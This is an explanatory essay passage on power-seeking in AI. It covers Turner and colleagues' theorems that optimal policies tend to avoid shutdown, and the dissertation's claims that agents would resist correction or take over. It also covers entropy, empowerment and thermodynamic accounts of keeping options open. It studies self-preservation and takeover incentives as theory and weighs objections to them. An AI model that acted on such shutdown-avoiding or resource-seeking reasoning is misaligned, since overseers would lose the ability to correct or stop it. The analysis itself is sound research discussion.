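In the middle column, right beats left by 2 to 1, as Proposition 6.9 requires, but shutdown also beats left by 2 to 1. The penalty rules out shutdown only if it falls on the shutdown state. It rules out left if it falls on either the left entrance or A, because the agent can't avoid A for long in that room.

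The last column is for an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. A one-time penalty at an entrance no longer affects this average. Left and shutdown now tie at 1 to 1, and right beats shutdown by 1 to 0. The paper's main results about shutdown are for such agents.

### Why optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown

For an agent that maximises its average reward, only where it spends its time in the long run matters. Staying in C for ever is one long-run pattern, and spending half its time in A and half in B is another. Theorem 6.13 compares sets of these patterns. If one set contains a copy of another, and neither shares a state with any remaining pattern that could be uniquely best, then optimal policies tend to end up in the first set. The right room has two places to stay and shutdown is only one, so for most reward functions an optimal policy ends up in the right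 room at least as often as in shutdown.

Theorem 6.13 needs less symmetry in the environment than the results that hold for every discount rate. Turner and colleagues expect it to apply to many standard test environments because these often repeat the same structure. For instance, if a robot can move freely among three similar rooms, its long-run patterns divide into three similar sets, one for each room.

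Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent could stay for ever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state, optimal policies tend to end up somewhere other than the first, though they may pass through it on the way. For example, a robot could idle for ever in the exact centre of a room. For most reward functions it has a better place to end up, but it may well cross the centre to get there. Shutdown is different because the agent can't leave it, so an agent that is going to end up elsewhere must never enter it.

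The paper illustrates this with Pac-Man, a video game in which the player moves through a maze and dies on touching a ghost. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but discard the usual score. They treat "game over" as a state that the player can never leave and that shows the final position of everything in the maze. In their example, a nearby ghost will kill the player if the player goes left, leading to a single "game over" state. The other directions keep thousands of other long-run patterns possible. By the corollary, policies that maximise average reward tend not to go left, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the usual score.

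Many of the alternatives that keep the player alive for now are also "game over" screens, reached later and with the maze in a different position. The result therefore shows that the player tends to avoid this particular death, not that it tries to live as long as possible. The result also depends on how the programmer records the states. If every death led to the same blank screen, the corollary would require some other state in which the player could stay forever, and a maze with moving ghosts might not have one. Thorstad bases an objection on this sensitivity to how we count states, using an imaginary "Dreamland" that replaces the single shutdown state with many.

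The corollary guarantees only that avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least as many shuffles of a reward function as shutdown is, but the margin can be large. In the two-room environment, suppose a reward function gives every state a different reward. Shutdown can be the best place to end up only if it has a higher reward than A, C and D, which is true for a quarter of the orbit. If there are *n* places to stay for ever, any one of them is best for at most one *n*th of such an orbit. With a thousand places, that is at most 0.1 per cent.

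Turner and colleagues expected stronger incentives to seek power in more complex environments but left the general question open. Turner's 2022 doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, includes the theorems, gives lower bounds on the strength of the tendency, and extends the results to agents that do not choose optimally.

### When seeking POWER is a detour

Turner and colleagues give an environment in which the action that seeks more POWER is usually not optimal. This proves that the theorems are not true by definition, even though POWER is the ability to obtain reward and optimal agents maximise reward.

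A row of three rooms has the properties described above. From the hallway, a robot can enter the first room or go straight to the second. In any room, it can stay for ever or move on to the next, but it can't go back. Rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, and the discount rate is very close to 1. From the first room, the robot can settle in the best of three rooms, so its POWER is close to 3/4. From the second, it can settle in the better of two, so its POWER is close to 2/3. The robot therefore seeks more POWER if it enters the first room than if it goes straight to the second.

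But the robot should enter the first room only if that room has the highest reward of the three, which is true for a third of reward functions. Otherwise the first room is a detour on the way to the second or third. Suppose the rewards are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 in that order. The robot will end up in the third room either way, and it loses 0.6 once by passing through the first. If the rewards are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3, it loses 0.4 at every step after skipping the first room.

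POWER is an average over reward functions, so one large gain can outweigh many small losses. The paper's measure of optimality instead counts the reward functions for which an action is best, so losing one step's reward counts as much as a loss that lasts for ever. In the row of rooms, the first room has more POWER, but the second is optimal for twice as many reward functions. POWER-seeking is more reliably optimal when two actions lead to sets of long-run patterns that don't overlap and one set contains a copy of the other. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. The theorem doesn't apply to the row of rooms because the two actions lead to overlapping destinations.

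### The assumptions about agents and environments

The theorems hold for environments with a finite number of states, in which the agent always knows which state it is in. Most real tasks don't meet these conditions. For example, a robot in a real café can't see behind the counter, and it may not know whether anyone is about to switch it off. Tarsney objects more generally that theorems of this kind make substantial assumptions about the situations in which an agent chooses. His own analysis uses decision trees that end and assigns utility to final outcomes, instead of using an endless path through a finite set of states.

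The copies also have to be exact. Suppose that whenever the agent tried to stay in C or D, it had a one-in-a-hundred chance of slipping into the other. It could still spend nearly all its time in whichever state it preferred, but staying there would no longer be an exact copy of staying in A, so the theorems would not apply to the choice between the rooms. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" acknowledges that such irregular randomness makes its conditions hard to meet, and calls for later work on "almost similar" sets of options. Such a small change in the environment probably wouldn't reverse the agent's incentives in general, but the theorems don't prove this.

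The results also assume that the agent finds the optimal policy, so POWER can include abilities that the agent has only in theory. Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. One of your possible policies is to choose the winning ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win.

They make the problem precise with an environment that has an astronomical number of actions. On one side, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. The other side has three final states, but two of them can each be reached by only one particular action, and every other action leads to the third. By the formula, the second side offers more POWER because it has three final states instead of two. An agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two special actions, so in practice it has two options on the first side and one on the second.

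Turner and colleagues suggest replacing the optimal policy in the formula for POWER with the best policy the agent knows. An agent could then gain POWER by learning, without changing its environment. For example, if rewards are uniformly random and the agent cares about the long run, its POWER at the start is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy final states, and 5/6 once it has learned to reach all five. However, the theorems use the original definition, and Turner and colleagues note that even learned policies that outperform people are rarely optimal in complicated environments.

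### Other agents and their resources

Nothing in the two-room example belongs to anyone else, and the theorems, unlike Benson-Tilsen and Soares's, don't establish whether agents will take resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that, at discount rates close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They do not yet formally understand whether, when or why POWER-seeking policies tend to disempower others.

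Thorstad points out that they give no extended argument for the conjecture, although the danger to humanity depends on it. Staying switched on is different from taking what other people need, and a robot might keep its options open by remaining on good terms with everyone in the café.

Harris provided some experimental support by extending POWER to environments with more than one agent. In the settings studied, agents whose final goals did not conflict still competed, on average, over states that were useful for reaching those goals. This makes the conjecture more plausible, because it suggests that agents can get in each other's way without wanting opposite things. But the result concerns how much agents value such states, so it supports the usefulness claim more directly than the pursuit claim.

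### How likely is any particular reward function?

The theorems describe incentives, meaning what would be optimal in a given environment under each reward function in an orbit. They don't establish which reward function a real system will have. Counting the functions in an orbit gives each the same weight, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some than others. If engineers build a machine whose only reward comes from the shutdown state, an optimal policy shuts the machine down, even though seven of the eight functions in that orbit put the reward somewhere else.

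Turner goes further in the dissertation. He argues that most possible goals conflict with human interests, so an intelligent agent would "very probably resist correction", and he predicts that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. Neither claim follows from the theorems alone. The first needs a premise about which goals such agents will have, and the second also needs something like the conjecture about resources. The paper states that its results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

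The other members of an orbit still matter because designers make mistakes, and some mistakes resemble a shuffle, as when a programmer attaches a reward to the wrong state. If the intended reward function would make the agent accept shutdown, but most of its shuffles would not, such a mistake could easily produce an agent with a reason to resist. Turner and colleagues note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

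How much this should worry us depends on which mistakes people are likely to make in practice. A programmer who wants a robot to bring coffee to a customer might reward it for reaching the counter instead, but is unlikely to swap the rewards for delivering the coffee and setting the café on fire. Thorstad observes that the model includes neither training nor the learning of values, so we can't use it to predict which of these errors to expect.

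## Entropy as a model of optimisation and of keeping options open

POWER averages what an agent could earn over many reward functions. Some researchers have tried to describe power-seeking without rewards by using entropy, a quantity from physics and information theory. The most ambitious proposal is that intelligent behaviour itself comes from a tendency to keep many futures open. If that were a law of nature, systems would seek power whatever their final goals, even if they had none.

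### What entropy measures

Entropy measures how many arrangements, or how much uncertainty, a description leaves open. Suppose you know only that a robot is at one of a café's eight tables, each equally likely. You can find it with three yes-or-no questions, so the entropy of its position is 3 bits. If you learn that it is at one of two tables, the entropy falls to 1 bit. The general formula also covers possibilities that are not equally likely:

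H = −Σ p log₂ p

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads nine times out of ten has about 0.47.

Physicists apply the same idea to matter. The entropy of a cup of coffee reflects how many arrangements of its molecules fit what we can measure from outside, such as its temperature and volume. There are vastly more arrangements in which milk has mixed with the coffee than in which it sits on top, so milk mixes by itself and doesn't unmix. More generally, the total entropy of an isolated system almost never falls, which is the second law of thermodynamics. A robot can still lower the entropy of one thing if it raises the entropy of something else by at least as much.

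### Optimisation power in bits

The alignment researcher John Wentworth, in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, describes optimisation as "pushing the world into a small set of states". For example, a café's dirty cups could be almost anywhere at closing time, but after a robot has tidied up, they are all on one shelf, wherever they started.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a way to quantify this in a 2008 post, *Measuring Optimization Power*. We rank all possible outcomes by the agent's preferences and find the fraction that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its optimisation power is then:

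bits = log₂(1 / fraction)

An agent that reaches the best of 1,024 possible outcomes has exerted 10 bits of optimisation power. If it reaches the second best, two outcomes are at least that good, and the figure is 9 bits. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. If some outcomes are more likely than others without the agent, we replace this fraction with the probability of doing at least as well by default.

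This quantity resembles entropy but depends on the agent's preferences. In Yudkowsky's example, the fate of the world depends on a switch that is at either 1 or 0, and you can't tell which. Forcing it to 1 removes one bit of uncertainty about the switch. By the second law, that bit of entropy has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. You care about the switch but not the photon, so the world has become more ordered by your standards, even though its physical entropy hasn't fallen. Yudkowsky adds that if we cared equally about every detail of the universe, the second law would make optimisation impossible.

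The number of bits of optimisation an agent exerts is a poor measure of how much power it seeks. One reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* describes an AI whose only goal is that a coin should not land heads on its next toss. The AI vaporises the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a vast structure that collects a star's energy, to keep checking that the coin is gone. It has exerted slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin had about a 50% chance of landing tails anyway. Another reader imagines a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous bank account and can then achieve far more than Einstein. Yudkowsky defines intelligence as efficient optimisation across many domains, rather than as a raw number of bits. His definition takes account of resources, which the number of bits leaves out.

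The measure also ignores how much better one outcome is than another. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such proposals, points out that reaching the second best of three outcomes should count for more if it is nearly as good as the best than if it is barely better than the worst. The review tries to include utilities, but under its first attempt, adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make the score as low as you like.

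### Where the analogy becomes exact

A theorem by the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, connects lowering entropy to having information. A controller that observes a system can remove at most this much entropy from it:

ΔH(with observation) ≤ ΔH(without observation) + I(X; C)

The last term is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller C, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a robot can flip Yudkowsky's switch or leave it alone, but cannot force it to a particular position. If the robot acts without looking, the switch is as uncertain as before. If it looks first and flips the switch only when the switch reads 0, the switch always ends at 1. This removes one bit of entropy using one bit of information, the most the theorem allows.

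This gives a precise sense in which information is useful, but only for goals that require lower entropy, and only when acting without observing isn't good enough. For example, a robot that can force the switch to 1 doesn't need to look at it first.

Wentworth's result restates expected utility maximisation as data compression. Each outcome gets a code, with shorter codes for outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose prompt coffee has a utility of 2, late coffee 1 and no coffee 0. Converting these utilities into probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1 gives code lengths of about 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits. Each extra unit of utility makes the code one bit shorter, so the agent maximises expected utility by minimising the average code length.

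"Towards Measures of Optimisation" notes that this translation only shifts the utilities by a constant and changes their sign. Doubling all the utilities also doubles the differences in bits, although the agent's preferences stay the same. Because the translation works for any utility function over a finite set of outcomes, including one that ranks shutdown highest, it doesn't show whether most agents will seek power.

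### Reward with a temperature

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning puts entropy into the agent's objective. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choice of action unpredictable. For a single choice, it picks the probabilities *p* that maximise:

Σ p(a) r(a) + T × H(p)

Here r(a) is the reward for action *a*, T is a number called the temperature, and H is the entropy of the choice, this time with natural logarithms. The solution is:

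p(a) = exp(r(a)/T) / Σ exp(r(b)/T)

The sum runs over all available actions *b*. In physics, this is the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability that a system in contact with a heat bath is in a particular state. Reward takes the place of negative energy, so actions with high rewards correspond to states with low energy. In a task with many steps, the formula uses the value of everything that can follow an action instead of the action's reward.

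Suppose that a robot can take a route with a reward of 1 or a route with a reward of 0:

| Temperature | Chance of the better route |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 73.1% |
| 5 | 55.0% |

At low temperatures the robot pursues reward strictly, and at high ones it chooses almost at random. This temperature is a setting that a programmer picks, usually to make the agent explore, and not a physical temperature.

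The bonus also makes the agent value having options. If a state offers *n* equally good actions, the agent values it at the reward for one of them plus T × ln *n*, where T is the temperature. At a temperature of 1, having two such actions instead of one adds about 0.69 to the state's value. The robot would give up to that much reward to have a choice, even if it had no further use for it. In the ordinary form of the method, the bonus counts actions rather than results, so if an engineer fits a second, identical button to a door, the robot values standing there more highly, although it can do nothing new.

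So an agent of this kind keeps options open partly as a final goal, because its objective rewards having them. The instrumental convergence thesis is about agents whose objectives don't include such a reward. As the temperature approaches zero, the entropy bonus disappears, and the agent values options only for the rewards they might lead to.

### Causal entropic forces

*Causal Entropic Forces* (Wissner-Gross and Freer, 2013, *Physical Review Letters*) went further and proposed a physical force that acts to keep futures open. The proposal starts from the entropic forces already known in physics. A stretched rubber band, for example, pulls back largely because its long molecules have more possible arrangements when crumpled than when straight. The strength of an entropic force is the temperature multiplied by the gradient of the entropy, which is how steeply the entropy rises as the system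 moves.

Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced present arrangements with future paths. For a system that starts in state X, they considered every path it might take over a period τ, called the time horizon. The causal path entropy measures how diverse these paths are:

S_c(X, τ) = −k_B ∫ Pr(path | X) ln Pr(path | X)

The integral runs over all possible paths, and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts the result into physical units. The causal entropic force is then:

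F = T_c ∇S_c

T_c is the "causal path temperature", which sets the strength of the force, and ∇S_c is the gradient of the path entropy. The force pushes the system towards states with more varied possible futures.

For example, a robot in a corridor of five cells can move one cell left or right at each step, or stay where it is, but it can't leave the corridor. It has nine possible two-step paths from the middle cell, eight from each cell next to the middle and five from each end. If all these paths are equally likely, the entropy is about 3.17 bits in the middle, 3 bits next to it and 2.32 bits at the ends, so the force pushes the robot towards the middle.

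If we join the ends of the corridor to make a ring, every cell has nine paths and the force vanishes. Wissner-Gross and Freer give this as one of three cases with no force, along with a time horizon of zero and a world with no randomness.

They applied the force to four simulated systems:

- **A particle in a box** moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls.
- **A cart with a hanging pole** swung the pole up and balanced it. From there, the cart could easily swing the pole to any other angle.
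- **In a tool puzzle,** a large disc stood for an animal, and an object lay in a tube too narrow for the disc to enter. The large disc knocked a smaller disc into the tube, which released the object.
- **In a cooperation puzzle,** two discs in separate compartments lined up and pushed down together on the two handles of a string. This pulled an object to where both could reach it.

These behaviours appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For example, the force had to be able to supply the energy to lift the pole, and the horizon had to be longer than the time the pole took to swing through half a circle.

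The puzzles resemble tests given to chimpanzees, crows and elephants, but food didn't drive the discs' behaviour. The path entropy covers all the moving parts of the system, and a loose object can take many more paths than one stuck in a tube, so freeing it raises the entropy directly. The results show that a single rule can produce behaviour resembling tool use, but not that animals use tools for this reason.

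### Whether the force is physics

Under the second law, total entropy tends to rise as things happen, but this doesn't imply that a force moves matter so as to keep its own future paths diverse. Wissner-Gross and Freer themselves note that if the particle had merely diffused through the box, its average position would have drifted towards the centre, but its most likely position would have stayed where it started. They added the causal entropic force to the equations of motion to explore its effects.

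Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, a psychologist and a computer scientist, objected in the *New Yorker* that the physics was made up. The science writer Philip Ball defended this kind of speculation in *Stuck in the middle again* (2013). He argued that physicists often ask what would happen if a system obeyed a different rule, and that the answer can be interesting even if real particles don't obey it. But Ball agreed that a promotional video for Wissner-Gross's start-up went much too far. According to the video, the start-up's software, Entropica, could make money trading stocks without being told to. Ball wondered whether the software had made any real money or only done well in a simple simulation.

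Ball's defence is reasonable for exploratory physics, but it doesn't help ground instrumental convergence in natural law. Showing what particles *would* do under an invented rule gives no reason to expect real agents to seek power.

A system that obeyed the rule would also need a way to respond to futures that haven't happened. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that an agent could estimate the force by sampling possible futures from a learned model of its world. Inside Science's *Physicist Proposes New Way To Think About Intelligence* (2013) reported that such a system must process information and predict its possible futures very quickly. A cart with such a model is already a planner. The equation describes the planner's goal, and much of its intelligence lies in the model and the search through futures.

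Wissner-Gross told Inside Science that Entropica "does not require the explicit specification of a goal". That is true in that nobody told it to balance the pole, but its programmers did tell it to maximise the diversity of future paths, which functions as a final goal. A robot with this objective seeks options for their own sake, like the maximum-entropy learner at a high temperature, so its behaviour can't show that robots with other goals would seek options too.

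*The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) more modestly presents the causal entropic principle as "an assertion about our knowledge" of a system's future path. If we know which paths are available but not which one the system will take, we give them all the same probability. We should then expect to find the system in states that lead to many paths, without assuming that any force pushes it there. This prediction depends on the assumption of equal probabilities, which fails for an agent known to want something in particular.

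### Kappen's objection and Canessa's

Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued that the equation doesn't produce the reported behaviour even if we accept the rule. The simulated systems receive random jolts of the same strength wherever they are. When time advances in small steps, the entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies added at each step. If each jolt is equally uncertain everywhere, the total is the same from every starting point, so the entropy has no gradient and produces no force.

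This argument does not apply to the robot in the corridor, which has fewer moves at a wall, but it does apply to a particle that bounces off a wall without losing energy. Kappen treats the particle's path as a mirror image of the path it would have taken without the wall, so the bounce leaves the entropy unchanged. If we record both position and momentum, different jolts still lead to different states after a bounce, so no futures merge. Absorbing walls could create a force, but Kappen points out that the walls in the examples are elastic.

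Kappen allows for two exceptions. His argument may fail if an observer can't see some of the moving parts, which might explain the two puzzles but not the particle or the pole. In continuous time, the path entropy becomes infinite, and entropy relative to some reference motion could replace it. That quantity can depend on the starting point, but Wissner-Gross and Freer didn't specify a reference motion. Kappen's objection undermines the claim that the published equation explains why the simulated cart balanced a pole, but it leaves open whether a planner that seeks diverse futures would do so.

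In *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, the physicist Enrique Canessa (2013) argued that he had published the main relations about a decade earlier in a simpler model. He also called the claim that adaptive behaviour maximises the diversity of future paths "only partially true", because another statistical approach could describe the same systems. These objections are mostly about priority and interpretation, and they are weaker than Kappen's calculation.

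### Empowerment

An agent's future can be open even if the agent has no control over it. Suppose a café floor shakes so violently that it throws a robot into one of nine cells at random. The robot's next position has about 3.17 bits of entropy, but the robot's actions don't affect where it lands.

Empowerment separates control from chance. It is the amount of information that an agent's actions can send to its own future observations:

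E_n(s) = max I(actions; observation after n steps)

The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its next *n* actions from state *s*. Information theorists call this maximum a channel capacity, the most information that can get through a noisy connection. We can imagine the robot trying to send a message to a friend who will see only where it is after *n* steps. On the shaking floor, its moves don't affect what the friend sees, so its empowerment is zero.

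If nothing is random, empowerment is just the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. Take a room of three by three cells, where a robot can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay put:

| Starting cell | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
| Middle of a side | 4 cells, 2 bits | 7 cells, 2.81 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |
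| Centre | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits | 9 cells, 3.17 bits |

The centre is best over one or two steps, as in the simulated box, but over four steps every cell is equally good. Someone has to choose the horizon, and that choice affects which states count as powerful.

### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

POWER uses a discount rate instead of empowerment's fixed horizon. Turner and colleagues argue in an appendix that this makes POWER a better measure of control, and describe two kinds of case in which empowerment gives odd results.

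In some environments, empowerment never settles on a value as the horizon grows. Suppose a hallway leads to two rooms, and each room leads only back to the hallway. After an odd number of steps, a robot that starts in the hallway can be in either room, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number, it must be in the hallway, so its empowerment is 0. POWER does settle on a value in this example. With random rewards between 0 and 1, a very patient robot spends half its time in the better room and half in the hallway, and its POWER approaches about 0.58.

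The other disagreement concerns choices along the way. Imagine two buildings, each with two corridors and two exits, where the robot stays at whichever exit it reaches. In the first building, the left corridor leads only to the left exit and the right corridor only to the right. In the second, each corridor leads to both exits. In both buildings, the robot can reach two places in one step and two places in any larger number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But the robot can take the left corridor and finish at the right exit only in the second building.

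POWER does differ between the two buildings. With the same random rewards and a discount rate of 0.5, it is about 0.62 in the first and 0.67 in the second. The gap shrinks as the robot becomes more patient, because the reward for passing through a corridor matters less. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring how actions affect whole paths instead of single future states. By that measure, empowerment would be 1 bit in the first building, which has two paths, and 2 bits in the second, which has four.

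An agent's behaviour also depends on whose empowerment it increases or reduces. Turner and colleagues cite research on games in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment became adversarial, and other work in which maximising human empowerment produced helpful behaviour. Greater empowerment may also have a drawback, since *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) reports a proof that an agent's capacity to steer the world can be in tension with its capacity to adapt to it.

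### Which explains which

Wissner-Gross and Freer explain intelligent behaviour by a tendency to keep futures open. Inside Science described this as the reverse of the science-fiction story in which machines first become intelligent and then try to take over the world. Turner thinks this explanation is backwards. Intelligent behaviour often leads an agent to keep its options open, he argues, but keeping options open need not make anything intelligent. The POWER theorems follow Turner's order, starting from agents that maximise reward.

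The two explanations predict different behaviour when using an option means giving up others. A robot whose goal is to deliver coffee keeps many routes open while it looks for the customer, then hands over the cup even if that leaves the robot with fewer options. A robot whose only goal is to keep diverse futures open has no reason to finish anything. The simulated cart balanced its pole because the pole could then swing anywhere, and it kept the pole balanced instead of going on to do something else.

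Turner and colleagues' example of three rooms in a row also distinguishes the two explanations. A robot that always prefers more available futures enters the first room, whereas a patient robot with random rewards should usually skip it. People's behaviour fits Turner's account better in this respect, since they save money and then spend it on a house.

Turner thinks evolution may have given people some liking for options as such. Some human values could be rules of thumb that natural selection favoured because they preserved an ability to achieve goals in general. A similar hypothesis is that evolution produces organisms that act as if they were maximising empowerment whenever they have no specific goal. If either is right, a person might enjoy having a full tank of petrol even with nowhere to go, because creatures that kept their options open in the past were more likely to survive.

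## Whether thermodynamics favours systems that capture more energy

Any agent that acts on the world needs free energy, whatever its final goal. Some writers also argue that physics favours the systems that capture the most energy. If that is right, systems might tend to seek resources even when their goals give them little reason to.

### Free energy as a universal input

Thinking uses energy as well as moving. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

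E = k_B T ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The erased memory loses one bit of entropy, as Yudkowsky's switch does when an agent forces it to 1, and that entropy has to go into the surroundings.

The minimum energy needed to erase a bit is tiny. Lifting a 300-gram cup of coffee by one metre takes about 3 joules, enough to erase about 10²¹ bits at that minimum. Present computers use far more. The bound also applies only to steps that lose information, and a computer can in principle avoid most of these by working reversibly, though this takes extra memory or time.

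Landauer's bound sets the minimum energy needed to erase information, but how much energy an agent will seek depends on its goals. Suppose two robots each erase 10²¹ bits to plan a delivery, which takes at least about 3 joules at room temperature. One robot's goal is to deliver a single cup, and the other's is to deliver as many as possible. Only the second would benefit from controlling a power station, because it could use the extra energy to make more deliveries.

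Physics therefore firmly supports the claim that free energy is useful, because every goal that requires work or irreversible computation requires some. It gives much less support to the claim that agents will seek more of it, since an agent may already have enough, or may find it easier to save energy than to acquire more.

(The neuroscientist Karl Friston's "free energy principle" uses the term for something else, a measure of how badly an agent's model predicts what it observes. An agent can reduce that quantity without gaining a single joule.)

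### Lotka and the maximum power principle

In 1922, the mathematical ecologist Alfred Lotka proposed that natural selection tends to increase the total flow of energy through the living world, as long as unused matter and energy remain. He reasoned that organisms compete for energy, and those better at capturing it and using it to survive and reproduce tend to multiply. A species that taps unused energy can grow without taking anything from others. Where the supply is fixed, he expected organisms that use energy economically to have an advantage.

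The ecologist Howard Odum developed this into the maximum power principle, which holds that the systems that survive competition are those that get the most *useful* power from their surroundings. Power here means energy per unit of time, as in physics. In 1955, Odum and the physicist Richard Pinkerton argued that getting the most useful power usually requires a compromise between speed and efficiency.

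A pulley shows why. A 10-kilogram weight sinks on one side and lifts a load on the other, against friction that grows in proportion to the speed. The figures for speed and power are in relative units:

| Load | Speed | Power used | Useful power | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 9 | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| 5 kg | 5 | 50 | **25** | 50% |
| 9 kg | 1 | 10 | 9 | 90% |

The machine uses energy fastest with the lightest load, but most of that energy goes into friction. It does the most useful work with the middle load. So even if the maximum power principle is true, it doesn't favour whatever uses the most energy.

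Some evidence supports the principle. In 2008, the ecologist John DeLong reported that it predicted the outcomes of laboratory experiments in which two species competed. But the result of such a contest can depend on how the competitors share their food. Some microbes ferment sugar, which yields energy quickly but leaves much of the sugar's energy unused. Others respire it, which is slower but yields more energy per molecule. In a well-stirred flask, the fermenting cells can win because any sugar that a respiring cell leaves is available to them. If each group of cells has its own patch of food, the respiring cells can leave more descendants.

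The principle is also hard to test in whole ecosystems. Researchers have to decide which power counts as useful and where the system ends, and a different decision can turn a failed prediction into a successful one. Lotka's argument is easier to defend, but it depends on natural selection, so it gives no reason to expect energy-seeking where nothing reproduces or competes.

### England's limit on self-replication

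The physicist Jeremy England looked for a connection between growth and energy that didn't depend on biological details. He started from a result by another physicist, Gavin Crooks. If a microscopic process releases heat into surroundings at a constant temperature, the process is more likely than its exact reverse by a factor of e^(heat / k_B T). For example, a process that releases 10 k_B T of heat is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse.

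England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, extended this to large-scale changes, such as one bacterium becoming two. For a simple replicator, he obtained:

q / (k_B T) + Δs ≥ ln(g / δ)

The left side is the total entropy produced by making one copy, where *q* is the heat released and Δs is the change in entropy inside the system, in units of k_B. On the right, *g* is the rate at which each replicator copies itself, and δ is the rate at which a copy turns back into the ingredients it came from. If copying is 1,000 times as fast as this reversal, making each copy must produce at least 6.9 units of entropy. If it is a million times as fast, the minimum is 13.8.

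A replicator that releases more heat can therefore have a higher maximum growth rate, other things being equal. But it can also grow faster by being less durable. If copying and reversal both become ten times as fast, the population grows ten times as fast, but the minimum heat released per copy stays the same because it depends on the two rates only through their ratio.

England applied this to a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles every hour and has a half-life of about four years. He estimated that it must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, compared with the 10 or so that the reaction releases. DNA is much more durable, with a half-life he took to be 30 million years. It would have to release 16 kilocalories per mole to grow as fast by the same reaction, more than the reaction can supply. He suggested that RNA's fragility could have given it an advantage early in the history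 of life.

England calculated that when the bacterium *E. coli* divides, it releases less than six times the minimum heat that thermodynamics allows. England (2012), a preprint of *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, had put the figure at less than three times. He didn't claim that bacteria must evolve towards this minimum, or that whatever releases more heat will grow faster. He wrote that thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow much faster on the same heat, but that the speed of its chemical reactions probably holds it back.

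### Whether the limit applies to real replicators

Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts England's general framework but argues that the inequality doesn't limit the growth and death rates that biologists measure, because δ refers to copies turning back into their original ingredients.

Suppose that a molecule X can copy itself from an ingredient A, and that X can also turn back into A unaided. Then A must sometimes turn into X unaided, too. Thermodynamics requires the ratio of copying to its reverse to equal the ratio of unaided formation to unaided breakdown. Suppose this ratio is 100. If 10 molecules break down unaided in some period and the reverse of copying removes one, then 1,000 form unaided and copying adds only 100. So when X disappears mainly through unaided breakdown, most new molecules of X appear without being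 copied, and X is hardly a replicator. Kolchinsky concludes that no replicator can have both a steady rate of copying per individual and a steady rate of breakdown into its original ingredients.

Real replicators avoid the contradiction because they decay into something other than their starting materials. A dead bacterium, for example, doesn't turn back into sugar and oxygen. Growth and decay are therefore separate processes, and no universal law connects their rates.

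England knew that his examples decayed in other ways, and assumed that they would revert to their original ingredients even more slowly. Kolchinsky replies that reversion needn't be slower, because the RNA molecule can revert by reacting with pyrophosphate, a by-product of copying. Researchers have seen this reaction take about a minute per unit of RNA when pyrophosphate is plentiful, whereas breakdown by water takes years.

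Even where England's assumption holds, the limit may be so low that it tells us almost nothing. Kolchinsky puts the observed death rate of *E. coli* at about 5 in 10,000 per generation. With that figure in place of δ, dividing must produce at least 7.6 units of entropy, which is less than a cell produces by splitting one molecule of its chemical fuel, ATP. England estimates that division actually produces about 50 billion times that minimum.

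This objection doesn't affect the more general relation between heat and irreversibility. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derived that relation again from different assumptions and treated England's approach as serious physics. Kolchinsky (2025) has since derived other limits for replicators, including how close a replicator can get to its maximum copying rate with a given chemical driving force, and how small a fitness difference natural selection can act on. These limits constrain what replicators can do with the energy they have, but don't imply that replicators will seek more of it.

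### Dissipative adaptation

England's second idea does concern a tendency. It applies to matter that some outside force keeps pushing, such as particles under a flickering light. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, asked which of two possible outcomes, II or III, is more likely after a given time. Their answer has four terms, each a difference between the two outcomes:

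ln(P(II) / P(III)) = ΔlnΩ + ΔlnR + ΔΨ − ΔΦ

- **Ω** is the number of microscopic arrangements that belong to the outcome.
- **R** is the probability of going back to the start in the same time. A high value makes an outcome *more* likely, because low barriers speed up movement in both directions.
- **Ψ** is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, in units of k_B T.
- **Φ** is a correction for how much that heat varies from one path to another.

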